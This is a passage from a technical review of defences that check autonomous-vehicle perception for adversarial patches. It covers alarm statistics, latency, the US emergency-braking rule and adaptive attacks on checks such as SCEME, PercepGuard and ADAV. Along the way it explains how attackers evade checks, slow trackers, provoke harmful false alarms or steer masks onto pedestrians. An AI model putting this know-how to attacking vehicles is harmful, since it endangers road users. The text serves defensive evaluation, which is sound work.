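A vote also discards information by treating a score just over the threshold the same as a very high one. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the scores themselves. After frame t, with consistency score xₜ, the running total is

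Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

and the test raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. The constant k lies between the typical clean score and the typical attacked score, so the total tends to shrink in normal driving and grow during an attack. Resetting it to zero stops a long clean drive from building up credit that an attacker could use.

ADAV's average scores were 25.5 for clean pairs of frames and 46.9 for attacked ones, so k is 36.2 if it is set halfway between them. If h is 40 and six frames score 27, 45, 48, 35, 50 and 47, the totals after each frame are 0, 8.8, 20.6, 19.4, 33.2 and 44.0, and the alarm comes at the sixth frame. The low score in the fourth frame reduces the total by only 1.2, although it would have interrupted a run of consecutive high scores.

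The test also works on yes-or-no flags. Each flagged frame adds ln(0.95/0.19), or 1.61, to the total, and each unflagged frame adds ln(0.05/0.81), or −2.78. In each ratio, the first number is the probability of that result under attack and the second is its probability in clean driving. If frames are independent, the average time between false alarms is at least eʰ frames, where h is the alarm threshold.

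Limiting false alarms to one an hour requires a threshold h of ln(108,000), or 11.6. An attack then takes about nine frames to detect on average. Limiting them to one in a thousand hours raises h to 18.5 and the average detection time to about 14 frames. On these assumptions, reducing false alarms a thousandfold delays detection by about five frames, or a sixth of a second.

A CUSUM may never react to a patch that raises the average score only to 32, because each frame then subtracts 4.2 from the total on average. Lowering k to 29 would let the total grow by 3 per frame on average, but clean frames would then subtract only 3.5 on average. Since clean scores have a standard deviation of 6.2, ordinary variation would set off more false alarms.

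### Errors that last through a scene

These results are too optimistic because they assume that frames are independent. False alarms are usually caused by something that is still there in the next frame, such as a wet road or an oddly shaped trailer.

ADAV's half-second comparison makes such runs likely. If a lorry pulls into view and changes the detector's output, every frame for the next half second is compared with a reference from before the lorry appeared. One ordinary event can therefore cause up to 15 flagged frames in a row, enough to satisfy any rule in the table.

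To see how much this matters, keep the overall share of flagged frames at 19% but suppose that a flagged frame follows another flagged frame 90% of the time. False alarms then come in runs that last ten frames on average. The number of runs that reach five frames is

108,000 × 0.19 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 1,350 an hour

The estimate of 22 false alarms an hour assumed independent frames. When frames are correlated, requiring ten flagged frames in a row instead of five still leaves about 800 an hour. The CUSUM limit meant to allow one false alarm an hour does no better, because eight flagged frames in a row are enough to exceed it and about 980 runs an hour are at least that long.

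Missed frames also tend to fall in the same attacks. Suppose the check flags every frame of 95% of attacks and no frame of the other 5%. An alarm that requires five flagged frames in a row then catches 95% of attacks within their first five frames, compared with 77% if each frame had an independent 95% chance of being flagged. But waiting longer never catches the remaining 5%, whereas with independent frames almost every attack would be caught within a second.

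A developer should therefore set m, n and h by running the whole rule over many hours of recorded driving and counting the alarms a passenger would have experienced, which is safer than calculating them from a published per-frame rate. Varied evidence helps more than extra frames from the same view, though it takes time to collect. A disagreement that persists as the car approaches from 40 metres to 20, or that appears on a second sensor, is harder to explain by one passing reflection.

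### How long the car can wait

The delay before an alarm has two main parts:

delay = frames waited for / frames per second + computing time

PercepGuard needs about five frames. At 30 frames a second, that takes 0.17 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres a second travels 5 metres. The video used to test PercepGuard ran at five frames a second, at which five frames take about one second and the car travels 30 metres. The car needs 56 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so at the lower frame rate it travels more than half that distance before the brakes come on.

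The paper gives the shorter time, 0.17 seconds, but the test doesn't establish it. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second moves only 25 centimetres in that time. Five boxes spanning 0.17 seconds show much less of how an object moves than five spanning a full second, and errors in placing the boxes could obscure that movement. Until someone tests PercepGuard on video at 30 frames a second, one second is the better estimate.

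Computing time is easier to reduce. The first version of PhySense took about 70 milliseconds if its steps ran one after another. Yu and colleagues measured each of them:

| Step | Milliseconds |
| --- | --- |
| Surface texture | 36.5 |
| Final choice of labels | 14.2 |
| Building the graph of objects | 11.8 |
| Size | 5.8 |
| Behaviour | 1.8 |
| Interactions | 0.1 |

Running steps in parallel cut the average time to 37 milliseconds. Further savings would reduce accuracy. Cutting the number of surface regions that PhySense examines from eight to one lowered the share of labels corrected from 98.3% to 95.2%. That loss might be acceptable in a fast car, because examining texture took half of the original time.

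A false alarm can also take computing time. ADAV runs at about a third of its normal speed while it finds and masks a patch, so an attacker who can keep setting off its alarm slows the detector even if the masking works perfectly.

### Attacks that slow the tracker

Some attackers try to increase the delay itself by making the detector report a very large number of false objects, rather than by hiding or relabelling a real one. Removing duplicate boxes and matching new boxes with tracks both involve comparing pairs, so the work can grow with the square of the number of objects. Matching 20 detections with 20 tracks involves 400 possible pairs, while 2,000 of each gives 4 million. False objects also pile up from frame to frame, because a tracker doesn't delete unmatched tracks at once.

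*SlowTrack* (2023) presents the first attack of this kind on detection and tracking together, with a 95% vehicle crash rate. The attack used full knowledge of the system, and the paper left open whether it would work in the physical world. *SlowPerception* (2024) tested a physical attack, filming from the viewpoint of a car during normal driving, deceleration and turning. Across the systems, scenes and computers tested, the attack delayed perception by an average of 2.5 seconds, with 1,918 tracks in the tracker's memory. This delay was shorter than in the paper's digital tests, but a car moving at 30 metres a second would still travel 75 metres on old information in that time.

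A consistency check that reads the tracker's output has to wait for the tracker, so it can't give an early warning. The check may also slow down as the number of objects rises. PhySense's texture analysis does, and if its running time grows in proportion, a hundred times as many objects would increase it from 36.5 milliseconds to 3.65 seconds.

The attack is easy to notice, however, because no street contains 1,900 road users at close range. A separate timer could raise an alarm whenever the object list arrives late, without examining any boxes. The system could also cap the number of tracks, but it would need a good rule for what to drop, or the false objects may push out a real pedestrian. *SlowTrack* notes that researchers had done little work on defences, and neither measure has test results like those for PercepGuard or ADAV.

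### What to do after an alarm

Each response does some harm when the alarm is false, and an attacker may set off a false alarm on purpose to cause that harm.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | How an attacker could provoke one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mask the suspicious region | Covers part of a real object | Draw the mask onto a person or sign |
| Correct the label | Replaces a correct label with a wrong one | Distort the object's boxes and leave its label alone |
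| Rely on another sensor | Loses what only the first sensor can measure | Make a working sensor look unreliable |
| Slow down | May cause a collision from behind | Show an obvious contradiction, such as a person moving at 100 km/h |
| Hand over to a person | Interrupts people and teaches them to ignore alarms | Repeat a cheap trick many times |

Masking is the mildest response when it covers the right pixels. ADAV masks small squares, so a mistake usually removes little of the image. But the right pixels are hard to find. Yu and colleagues tested two defences that try to repair the image, using attacks that changed an object's label. Jujutsu, which locates a suspected patch and fills the area with reconstructed content, recovered the correct label in 11.4% of cases. DiffPure, which reprocesses the whole image with a generative model, recovered it in 25.3%.

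Jujutsu missed 79.8% of the attacks, and the areas it chose had an average IoU of only 0.51 with the real patches, so parts of many patches remained. DiffPure changed the detector's answer for 98.2% of attacked images, usually to another wrong label, and it sometimes caused the detector to mislabel an unattacked object. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to image size, because DiffPure's model was trained on smaller images than the detector used. A version trained for driving might do better.

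An attacker could also try to control where the mask goes. A pattern on a pedestrian's coat might not change the detector's output but cause the defence to place the mask there, which would hide the pedestrian. Mu's patches were all designed to suppress detections, so the tests don't show how easy this would be.

Correcting the label improves accuracy only if the check is right more often than the detector when they disagree. In its developers' tests, PhySense corrected the labels of about 98% of attacked objects. But when attacks are rare, the detector is right in nearly all disagreements. With a false alarm rate of 5%, automatic correction would replace about one correct label in 20 with a wrong one. In the retest by Yu and colleagues, PercepGuard often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles, and a system that accepted such corrections could predict that a pedestrian would move like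 a car.

Man and colleagues advise against using an alarm to dismiss an object. They recommend reporting an anomaly to the planning software, which can keep the object in its plans. They also suggest combining PercepGuard's output with other evidence, such as shape and colour, in a weighted vote on the true label.

Keeping both labels seems safer than choosing one, since the planner can look for a path that is acceptable whether the object is a car or a person. Sometimes no such path exists. If the car ahead on a motorway carries a screen that makes it look like a person, the planner would, to be cautious, have to stop for a person but keep up with traffic behind a car. The object's measured speed resolves this case, because the following car is not about to hit a solid object that is moving ahead of it at the same speed.

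Relying on another sensor works well when the check shows which sensor is wrong. If it doesn't, an attacker can easily disable a working sensor. Suppose a system ignores its camera after repeated conflicts with the LiDAR. A patch that causes such conflicts would stop the system from using the camera to read signs and traffic lights, and the attacker would then have only the LiDAR left to fool. Ignoring the camera for only one object or one part of the image, and only for a few seconds, reduces the damage.

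If a car slows gently, at 1 metre per second squared, for two seconds, it ends up 2 metres closer to a vehicle behind whose driver hasn't reacted. Emergency braking at 6 metres per second squared brings it 12 metres closer in the same time. If the car brakes hard to a stop from 30 metres per second, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, that driver needs a gap of 45 metres to avoid a collision, which is more than many people leave.

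Provoking this response may be easier than fooling the car in the usual way. When Man and colleagues showed ordinary photographs of people on the screen in their road tests, the detector recognised a person in 63.2% of cases, and PercepGuard raised an alarm in 83.3% of those. An attacker who only wanted an alarm would have got one in about half of attempts. If the car responds by braking hard, the check causes the outcome it was meant to prevent.

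Handing over to a person works only if the person has time to react. A driver who needs five seconds to look up and understand the situation travels 150 metres at 30 metres a second. Mu points out that DetectorGuard, an earlier defence, only issues an alert and leaves a person to deal with the attack. An alert alone may be acceptable for a slow delivery robot. Man and colleagues note that PercepGuard's misses on the road came at walking pace, where a driver could intervene. With no driver on board, the alarms go to remote staff. If each car in a fleet of 100 raised 30 false alarms an hour, the staff would receive 3,000 an hour, or one every 1.2 seconds.

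These risks suggest different waiting times for different responses. A car can slow gently on weak evidence, because it can undo that within a second. It should wait for much stronger evidence before deleting an obstacle or switching off a sensor. A check should never delay emergency braking for an obstacle that the other sensors confirm.

### US rules on automatic braking

Regulators also have to weigh missed obstacles against needless braking, though they are concerned with ordinary errors rather than patches. The relevant U.S. rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in May 2024 and amended that November in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

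The rule requires new cars to brake automatically for a vehicle ahead at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h, and for a pedestrian between 10 and 73 km/h. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, the car must avoid any contact. Carmakers asked NHTSA to let a car pass if it avoided contact in, for example, five out of seven runs, but NHTSA refused.

An attacker could exploit the different speed ranges. At 108 km/h, the rule requires braking for a car ahead but not for a pedestrian. If a carmaker built only what the rule requires and chose the speed range by the object's label, a patch that made the system label a car as a person could switch off emergency braking for that car.

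The tests also leave little time for voting. In one, both cars are travelling at 80 km/h, as little as 12 metres apart, when the one in front brakes. If they brake equally hard, the car behind has about half a second for everything from sensing to building up brake pressure. It can gain time by braking harder, but a check that delayed braking by a full second would let the car travel 22 metres before it began to slow. Waiting for five frames at 30 frames a second is more manageable, as it takes about 0.17 seconds. According to the carmakers' petition, NHTSA's research on three vehicles found that braking times already varied by at least 0.15 seconds.

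FMVSS 127 includes two false activation tests, which check that a car doesn't brake needlessly. The definitions in the eCFR, a regularly updated online version of US federal regulations, refer to a steel trench plate, which road crews lay over a hole and which reflects radar strongly but is safe to drive over. Passing such tests shows that a car can handle two known causes of false braking, but not that it rarely brakes falsely in traffic. A car that brakes needlessly once in 100 hours would almost certainly behave well for a few minutes on a track.

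Two other provisions affect how a carmaker could respond to an alarm. The car must warn the driver if it detects a malfunction or adjusts its braking system so that the system no longer meets the standard. A system that stopped relying on its camera after an alarm might have to show this warning, so an attacker who set off the alarm could set off the warning too. The rule also allows automatic deactivation in certain situations but bars a manual control whose only purpose is to turn automatic braking off, so drivers annoyed by false braking would not have one.

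Carmakers have objected strongly to FMVSS 127. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) quotes the president of their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, as saying the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". NHTSA had estimated that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. In January 2025, the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court put the case on hold the next month, and it was still on hold in April 2026.

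On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the rule's deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Despite the title, the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change. The agency says that 2025 models still have trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users.

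NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and on the safety risks of unexpected braking, with comments due within 60 days of the proposal's official publication. Designers of consistency checks lack a measured rate of needless braking to compare with their own, and figures per hour or per kilometre from cars already on the road would provide one.

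## Testing a check against an attacker who knows it

Figures on needless braking would help designers decide how many false alarms to accept, but the detection rate at a given false alarm rate depends on the attacker. PercepGuard detected nearly all digital patches made only to change a label, but as few as 85.7% of those made to fool the check as well. A test that omits the second kind of patch measures performance only against attackers who don't know about the check.

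### Assumptions about the attacker

Before running any attack, the tester should write down a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. For a consistency check it needs to cover:

- the goal: hiding, misclassification or creation, and for which objects;
- knowledge: nothing about the check (unaware), its design but not its trained settings (grey-box), or everything (white-box);
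- sensors: which ones the attacker can influence, including clocks and speed readings;
- the scene: how large the patches are, how many there are, and whether the pattern can change;
- timing: whether the patch is already working when the object comes into view.

The timing of the patch is easy to overlook. In Mu's test of ADAV, every patch appeared at least one second into the clip, so ADAV always had the half second of patch-free video it needs at the start. The results don't cover a car that pulls out of a side road with a patch already showing on its screen. The number of attackers also matters, and *Dynamic Deception* (2026) tests pedestrians in patterned T-shirts both alone and in groups that act together.

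With the threat model fixed, a sensible order of testing is:

1. Run the check on ordinary driving, set the threshold there and leave it alone afterwards.
2. Replace the patch with a random pattern of the same size.
3. Run an attack that ignores the check.
4. Run attacks designed for this particular check, with enough computing time that more no longer helps.
5. Report the share of all attempts that fool the detector and the check together.
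6. Repeat the strongest attack with real sensors, and in a simulation where the vehicle reacts.

Step 2 guards against a badly chosen measure of success. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests patches on planners that turn camera images directly into a driving path. On one recorded drive, a patch of random texture had a 100% attack success rate against one of four planners, yet the collision rate did not change for any of the four.

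### Two goals in one pattern

Attackers usually make a patch by optimisation. A computer adjusts the pattern repeatedly to reduce a number, called the loss, that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal. An adaptive attack adds a second term:

total loss = detector loss + λ × check loss

The first term is low when the detector makes the error the attacker wants, and the second is low when the consistency score looks normal. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts, and λ = 0 gives the unaware attack. If λ is very large, the patch may evade the check only because it fails to fool the detector, as a blank sheet of paper would. An evasion rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the rate of fooling the detector. The tester should try several values of λ and report the highest combined success rate.

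Physical limits can make the two goals conflict. To get past PercepGuard, a patch has to change both the label and the shape of the box. It has to do both with the same small area, in colours that a printer or screen can reproduce, and from every angle at which the camera sees it. A comparison with LiDAR restricts the attacker more, because coloured ink hardly changes the car's laser echoes.

Sometimes the goals don't conflict at all, as when a steadier hiding patch also gives a cross-frame check less to find.

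PhySense searched for evasive patterns by trial and error, and at most 12.0% got past its check. A better or longer search might have raised that figure, which is the usual weakness of adaptive tests.

### Thirteen defences that passed their own tests

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences published at three leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues bypassed all thirteen defences using only well-known techniques. The developers of twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the results.

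Most of these defences protect image classifiers against faint noise, so their results are weak evidence about patches. But one defence, for speech recognition, checks consistency over time. It transcribes the first part of a recording, transcribes the whole recording, and raises an alarm if the two disagree about the first part. Its developers had tried three adaptive attacks, one of them almost exactly what Tramèr and colleagues would have chosen. The group's own version of that attack fooled both the recogniser and the check every time. The median change needed to the sound was 46 on a scale of 65,536 levels, only about 12% more than the 41 needed without the check.

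Another defence combines several networks trained to differ from one another. Its developers reported 48% accuracy under attack. Larger optimisation steps cut this to 26%, and running 250 steps instead of 10 cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding a second kind of attack brought it to zero. The original test had stopped too early, and none of these changes to the attack were specific to the defence.

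The paper describes several signs that an adaptive test is too weak:

- It does no better than an attack that ignores the defence.
- More steps or a fresh start still improve it.
- It sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it may change. An attacker who can replace the whole input should always succeed eventually.

The last sign must be interpreted carefully when a check uses several sensors. An attacker who controls every pixel of the camera image still can't remove a car from the LiDAR data, so an attack's failure against a cross-modal check may be genuine. If the threat model lets the attacker control both sensors, the sign applies again.

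Tramèr and colleagues also note that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Resisting an attack designed for a different check is therefore little evidence that a check is strong. They recommend designing a new attack by hand for each defence and moving results for attackers unaware of the defence to an appendix.

### SCEME and the attack that evaded it

Checks on whether the objects in a scene belong together had a similar history. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, introduced SCEME, which looks for detections that don't fit their surroundings. A "speed limit" label beside a zebra crossing is suspicious, for example, because a stop sign is more usual there. The check works as follows:

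1. Faster R-CNN, the detector it protects, proposes regions of the image that may contain objects.
2. A second network passes information between the regions and from the whole scene. It records each region's own features and how its surroundings alter them, which together form a context profile.
3. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild its input, tries to rebuild the profile. Each class has its own autoencoder, trained on unattacked examples.
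4. The error in the rebuilt profile is the consistency score, and a large error raises an alarm.

SCEME's AUC was between 87% and 99% for hiding, misclassification and creation attacks on two photo collections, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. On 1,000 altered stop signs, it detected 54% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 74% at 1% and 93% at 10%. These rates are per region, so if an image has 100 regions with independent errors, a 0.1% false alarm rate means a false alarm in about one image in ten.

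Li and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the detector, but the main text of their paper contains no attack on SCEME itself. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) reported one the following year in *ADC*. Their attacker added faint noise across the whole image, optimised to produce both the wrong label and ordinary-looking context profiles. They set SCEME's threshold so that it flagged 10% of unattacked images.

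The table gives the results for a white-box attacker. The evasion rate covers only attacks that fooled the detector, so multiplying it by the rate at which attacks fooled the detector gives the share of all attacks that fooled both the detector and the check.

| Goal and photos | Unaware attack fools both | Adaptive attack fools detector | Adaptive attack evades SCEME | Adaptive attack fools both |
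| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misclassification, VOC | 19% | 89% | 91% | 80% |
| Hiding, VOC | 30% | 99% | 87% | 86% |
| Creation, VOC | 39% | 68% | 96% | 66% |
| Misclassification, COCO | 11% | 87% | 84% | 73% |
| Hiding, COCO | 11% | 91% | 76% | 69% |
| Creation, COCO | 15% | 66% | 86% | 57% |

In most rows of the results table, attacks fooled the detector less often when they also had to evade SCEME. On VOC, for example, the share of false objects that the detector accepted fell from 91% to 68%. These drops were far too small to protect the system.

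In one image, the attack made the detector report a car as a television and part of the car park as a table, which made the television more plausible. A patch on the car could not easily produce the table as well. When Yin and colleagues confined the noise to the target object on the VOC dataset, combined success fell from 80% to 59% for misclassification attacks and from 66% to 33% for creation attacks. It fell only from 86% to 79% for hiding attacks, because a missing object seldom contradicts its surroundings. Success also tended to fall as the number of objects in the image rose.

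Keeping SCEME's trained settings secret hardly helped. A grey-box attacker, who trained a copy of the system on different photos, fooled both the detector and the check in 81% of misclassification attempts, slightly more often than the white-box attacker did.

These were digital changes to single images, and everything SCEME compares comes from the pixels the attacker controls. The result is strong evidence against relying on context within one camera image, but much weaker evidence against comparing the image with LiDAR data.

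### Eleven patch defences under one test

Defences tested on different data are hard to compare. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences against 13 patch attacks on 11 detectors, mostly for detecting people. Every defence worked on one camera image at a time, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence about checks that use several frames or sensors.

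Under hiding attacks, the average precision for detecting people was 30.7 out of 100 without a defence. NutNet raised this to 76.5, PAD to 76.1 and NAPGuard to 75.9. DIFFender, Zmask and Jedi did worst of the nine defences tested, at 56 to 59.

The defences ranked differently when the attacker knew how they worked. Adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC, which finds and removes the patch's pixels, but had little effect on PAD. They affected DIFFender less than NutNet, and the scores of Zmask and Jedi also dropped relatively little. But DIFFender, Zmask and Jedi had the three lowest scores before the adaptive attacks, so a small drop doesn't make them the safest choice.

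The reason a defence withstands an attacker who knows it matters as much as its score. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to a complex model that is hard to optimise against, and DIFFender's to randomness. Tramèr and colleagues overcame both obstacles in other defences, so a better attack might do the same here. Zmask and Jedi offer better evidence of lasting protection. Zmask looks for unusually strong responses inside the network, Jedi looks for areas of high visual complexity, and a patch that suppresses these properties to evade the defence loses some of its power to mislead the detector.

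PAD also takes about 30 seconds to process an image, during which a camera running at 30 frames per second records another 900. In a physical test with 540 images, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches, and several defences that had scored lower in digital tests outperformed it.

Results can depend heavily on the choice of patches, so a test that uses only patches like those in the training data can miss a severe weakness. With SAC in place, precision was 51.8 against the T-SEA attack but only 4.2 against AdvCloak. After the researchers retrained SAC on a wider collection of patches that did not include AdvCloak, precision against AdvCloak rose to 71.3.

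### When a missed frame becomes a missed stop

All these scores weight every frame equally, but errors matter most where the vehicle still has time to act. Wang and colleagues, in their 2023 study of stop signs, defined a critical range from where the detector can first find the sign to where the car must begin to brake. They redesigned two published attacks to concentrate on that range. The next table shows the effect at 25 miles an hour, with ten simulated runs per row.

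| Attack and detector | Sign hidden, all distances | Sign hidden, critical range | Runs past the stop line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 on YOLOv2, original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
| RP2 on YOLOv2, redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv3, original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLOv3, redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% |

The original RP2 never caused a violation, while the redesigned FTE caused one in four runs out of ten, although both hid the sign about equally often overall. At 35 miles an hour, a redesigned attack on YOLOv5 made the car pass the line every time, although it hid the sign in only 62.3% of frames. The car still ran the sign in all ten runs when the tracker kept the sign for longer, deleting it only after 40 consecutive misses, and hard braking was available.

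The study's main conclusion, that existing attacks had no effect on the vehicle, applies to stop signs. The researchers also tested an existing T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from detectors, and the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average. Their redesigned pattern raised this to 82%. They give no collision rate for an ordinary T-shirt, so some of the collisions in the 47% may be due to the detectors' own limits. Still, the result hardly supports a general claim that attacks designed on single frames are harmless.

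A check needs to be evaluated the same way. If it flags 95% of attacked frames but misses the ones in the critical range, it will score well even though the car will not stop. A more useful measure is the share of attacked approaches in which the alarm comes before the last point where the car could brake safely.

Measuring this requires a closed-loop test, in which the vehicle's reactions change what its sensors record next. Recorded video won't work because it stays the same even if the car brakes. *Dynamic Deception* first tests the detector alone, ignoring steering and brakes, and then tests whether the car slows to a complete stop.

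Several studies since 2023 have added a defence to the loop or measured driving more fully:

- *AdROD* (2026), published in August, puts Wang and colleagues' redesigned kind of patch on a stop sign in the Carla simulator. It counts missed and marginal stops with and without a defence, at several speeds. It also runs perception less often than the 20 control decisions made each second, which is a good test for any check that takes a lot of computing time. The defence is a more robust detector rather than a consistency check.
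- *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* tests a consistency check in the loop, though against false data from another vehicle instead of a patch. The attack caused needless braking on 9 of 12 roads, cutting speed by 52% within a second on average. The check flagged all 22 attacked runs, whether or not the attack worked. With 22 runs, one can be 95% confident only that the true detection rate is above 87%.
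- Sahu and colleagues measured attacks on complete driving systems by driving score, the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions. A car that completes 80% of its route with a penalty factor of 0.6 scores 48 out of 100. They evaluated their attack detector separately.

*Off the Rails* falls between replay and a full closed-loop test because it scores the planners' planned paths on recorded drives. One patch design, used throughout, raised the rate of dangerously short times to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% for the planner DiffusionDrive.

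Simulation still leaves out much of what happens to a printed pattern on a real road. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that tests driving software first alone, then on its real computing hardware, and finally in a real vehicle connected to the simulated scene. A developer could use such stages to discard weak checks cheaply before testing on a track.

### What a mathematical guarantee covers

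A defence that passes a good adaptive test may still fail against a better attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change certain outputs. ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard, the two certified defences in the 2025 benchmark, offer guarantees for single images, within limits on the number and size of patches. With one patch on YOLOv3, they reached an average precision of about 69, compared with 87 for NutNet, which has no guarantee. The computation ObjectSeeker needs also grows exponentially with the number of patches.

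For several sources of data, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, present what they describe as the first certified defence. It takes many small random samples from each source, makes a prediction from each sample and lets the predictions vote. An attacker who changes only a few items will miss many of the samples. Let q be the probability that a sample contains none of the changed items. In the worst case, every other sample switches its vote from the right answer to the runner-up, so the guarantee requires

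winner's share of the vote − runner-up's share ≥ 2(1 − q)

One test of MMCert used a model that recognises emotions from 108 video frames and a soundtrack. Each vote used 5 frames and 1,000 audio samples. If the attacker changes eight frames and eight audio samples, q is about 0.61 and the required lead is 0.78. MMCert guaranteed the right answer for over 40% of clips under that attack, while an older method guaranteed it for none. With ten changes in each source, the required lead rises to 0.93. MMCert couldn't guarantee the right answer for any clip, because the researchers used only 100 votes, and even a unanimous result can't establish a lead above 0.86 at their level of confidence.

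The other test marked out the road using a camera image and a depth image. Each vote used 9,000 of the camera image's 465,750 pixels. A lead can't exceed 1, so q must be at least one half, which allows only about 35 changed camera pixels even if the attacker doesn't change the depth image. A patch six pixels square is too large because it changes 36. The video guarantee similarly fails because a patch that stays in view changes every frame.

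MMCert therefore provides a guarantee across frames and sensors, but only for scattered changes to a few items. It doesn't cover object detection or alarms, and the patches described here far exceed its limits.

### A checklist, applied to SCEME

If a check has no guarantee, readers have to judge it by its tests. The table below lists what a report on a check should state and what the 2020 paper on SCEME states for each item. The paper is unusually clear on several of them.

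| What to state | SCEME |
| --- | --- |
| Goals and objects | All three goals; 20 classes from VOC and 11 from COCO |
| Attacker's knowledge | Everything about the detector; no attack on the check in the main text |
| What the attacker can change | One object or background area; stickers added digitally |
| Timing and sensors | Single images from one camera |
| Unit counted | Regions; one flagged region is enough to detect an altered object |
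| Detection and false alarms together | 54% at 0.1%, 74% at 1% and 93% at 10%, for stop signs |
| False alarms in ordinary use | None given per hour; the images are unrelated photographs |
| Delay | No running time in the main text |
| Cases with nothing to check | Under 1% of hiding attacks left no region to examine |
| Simpler alternatives | A version using only each region's own features detected 33% at 0.1% |
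| Effect on the vehicle | Not tested |

On VOC, Yin and colleagues' adaptive attack reduced the share of successful misclassifications that SCEME detected from 80% to 9%.
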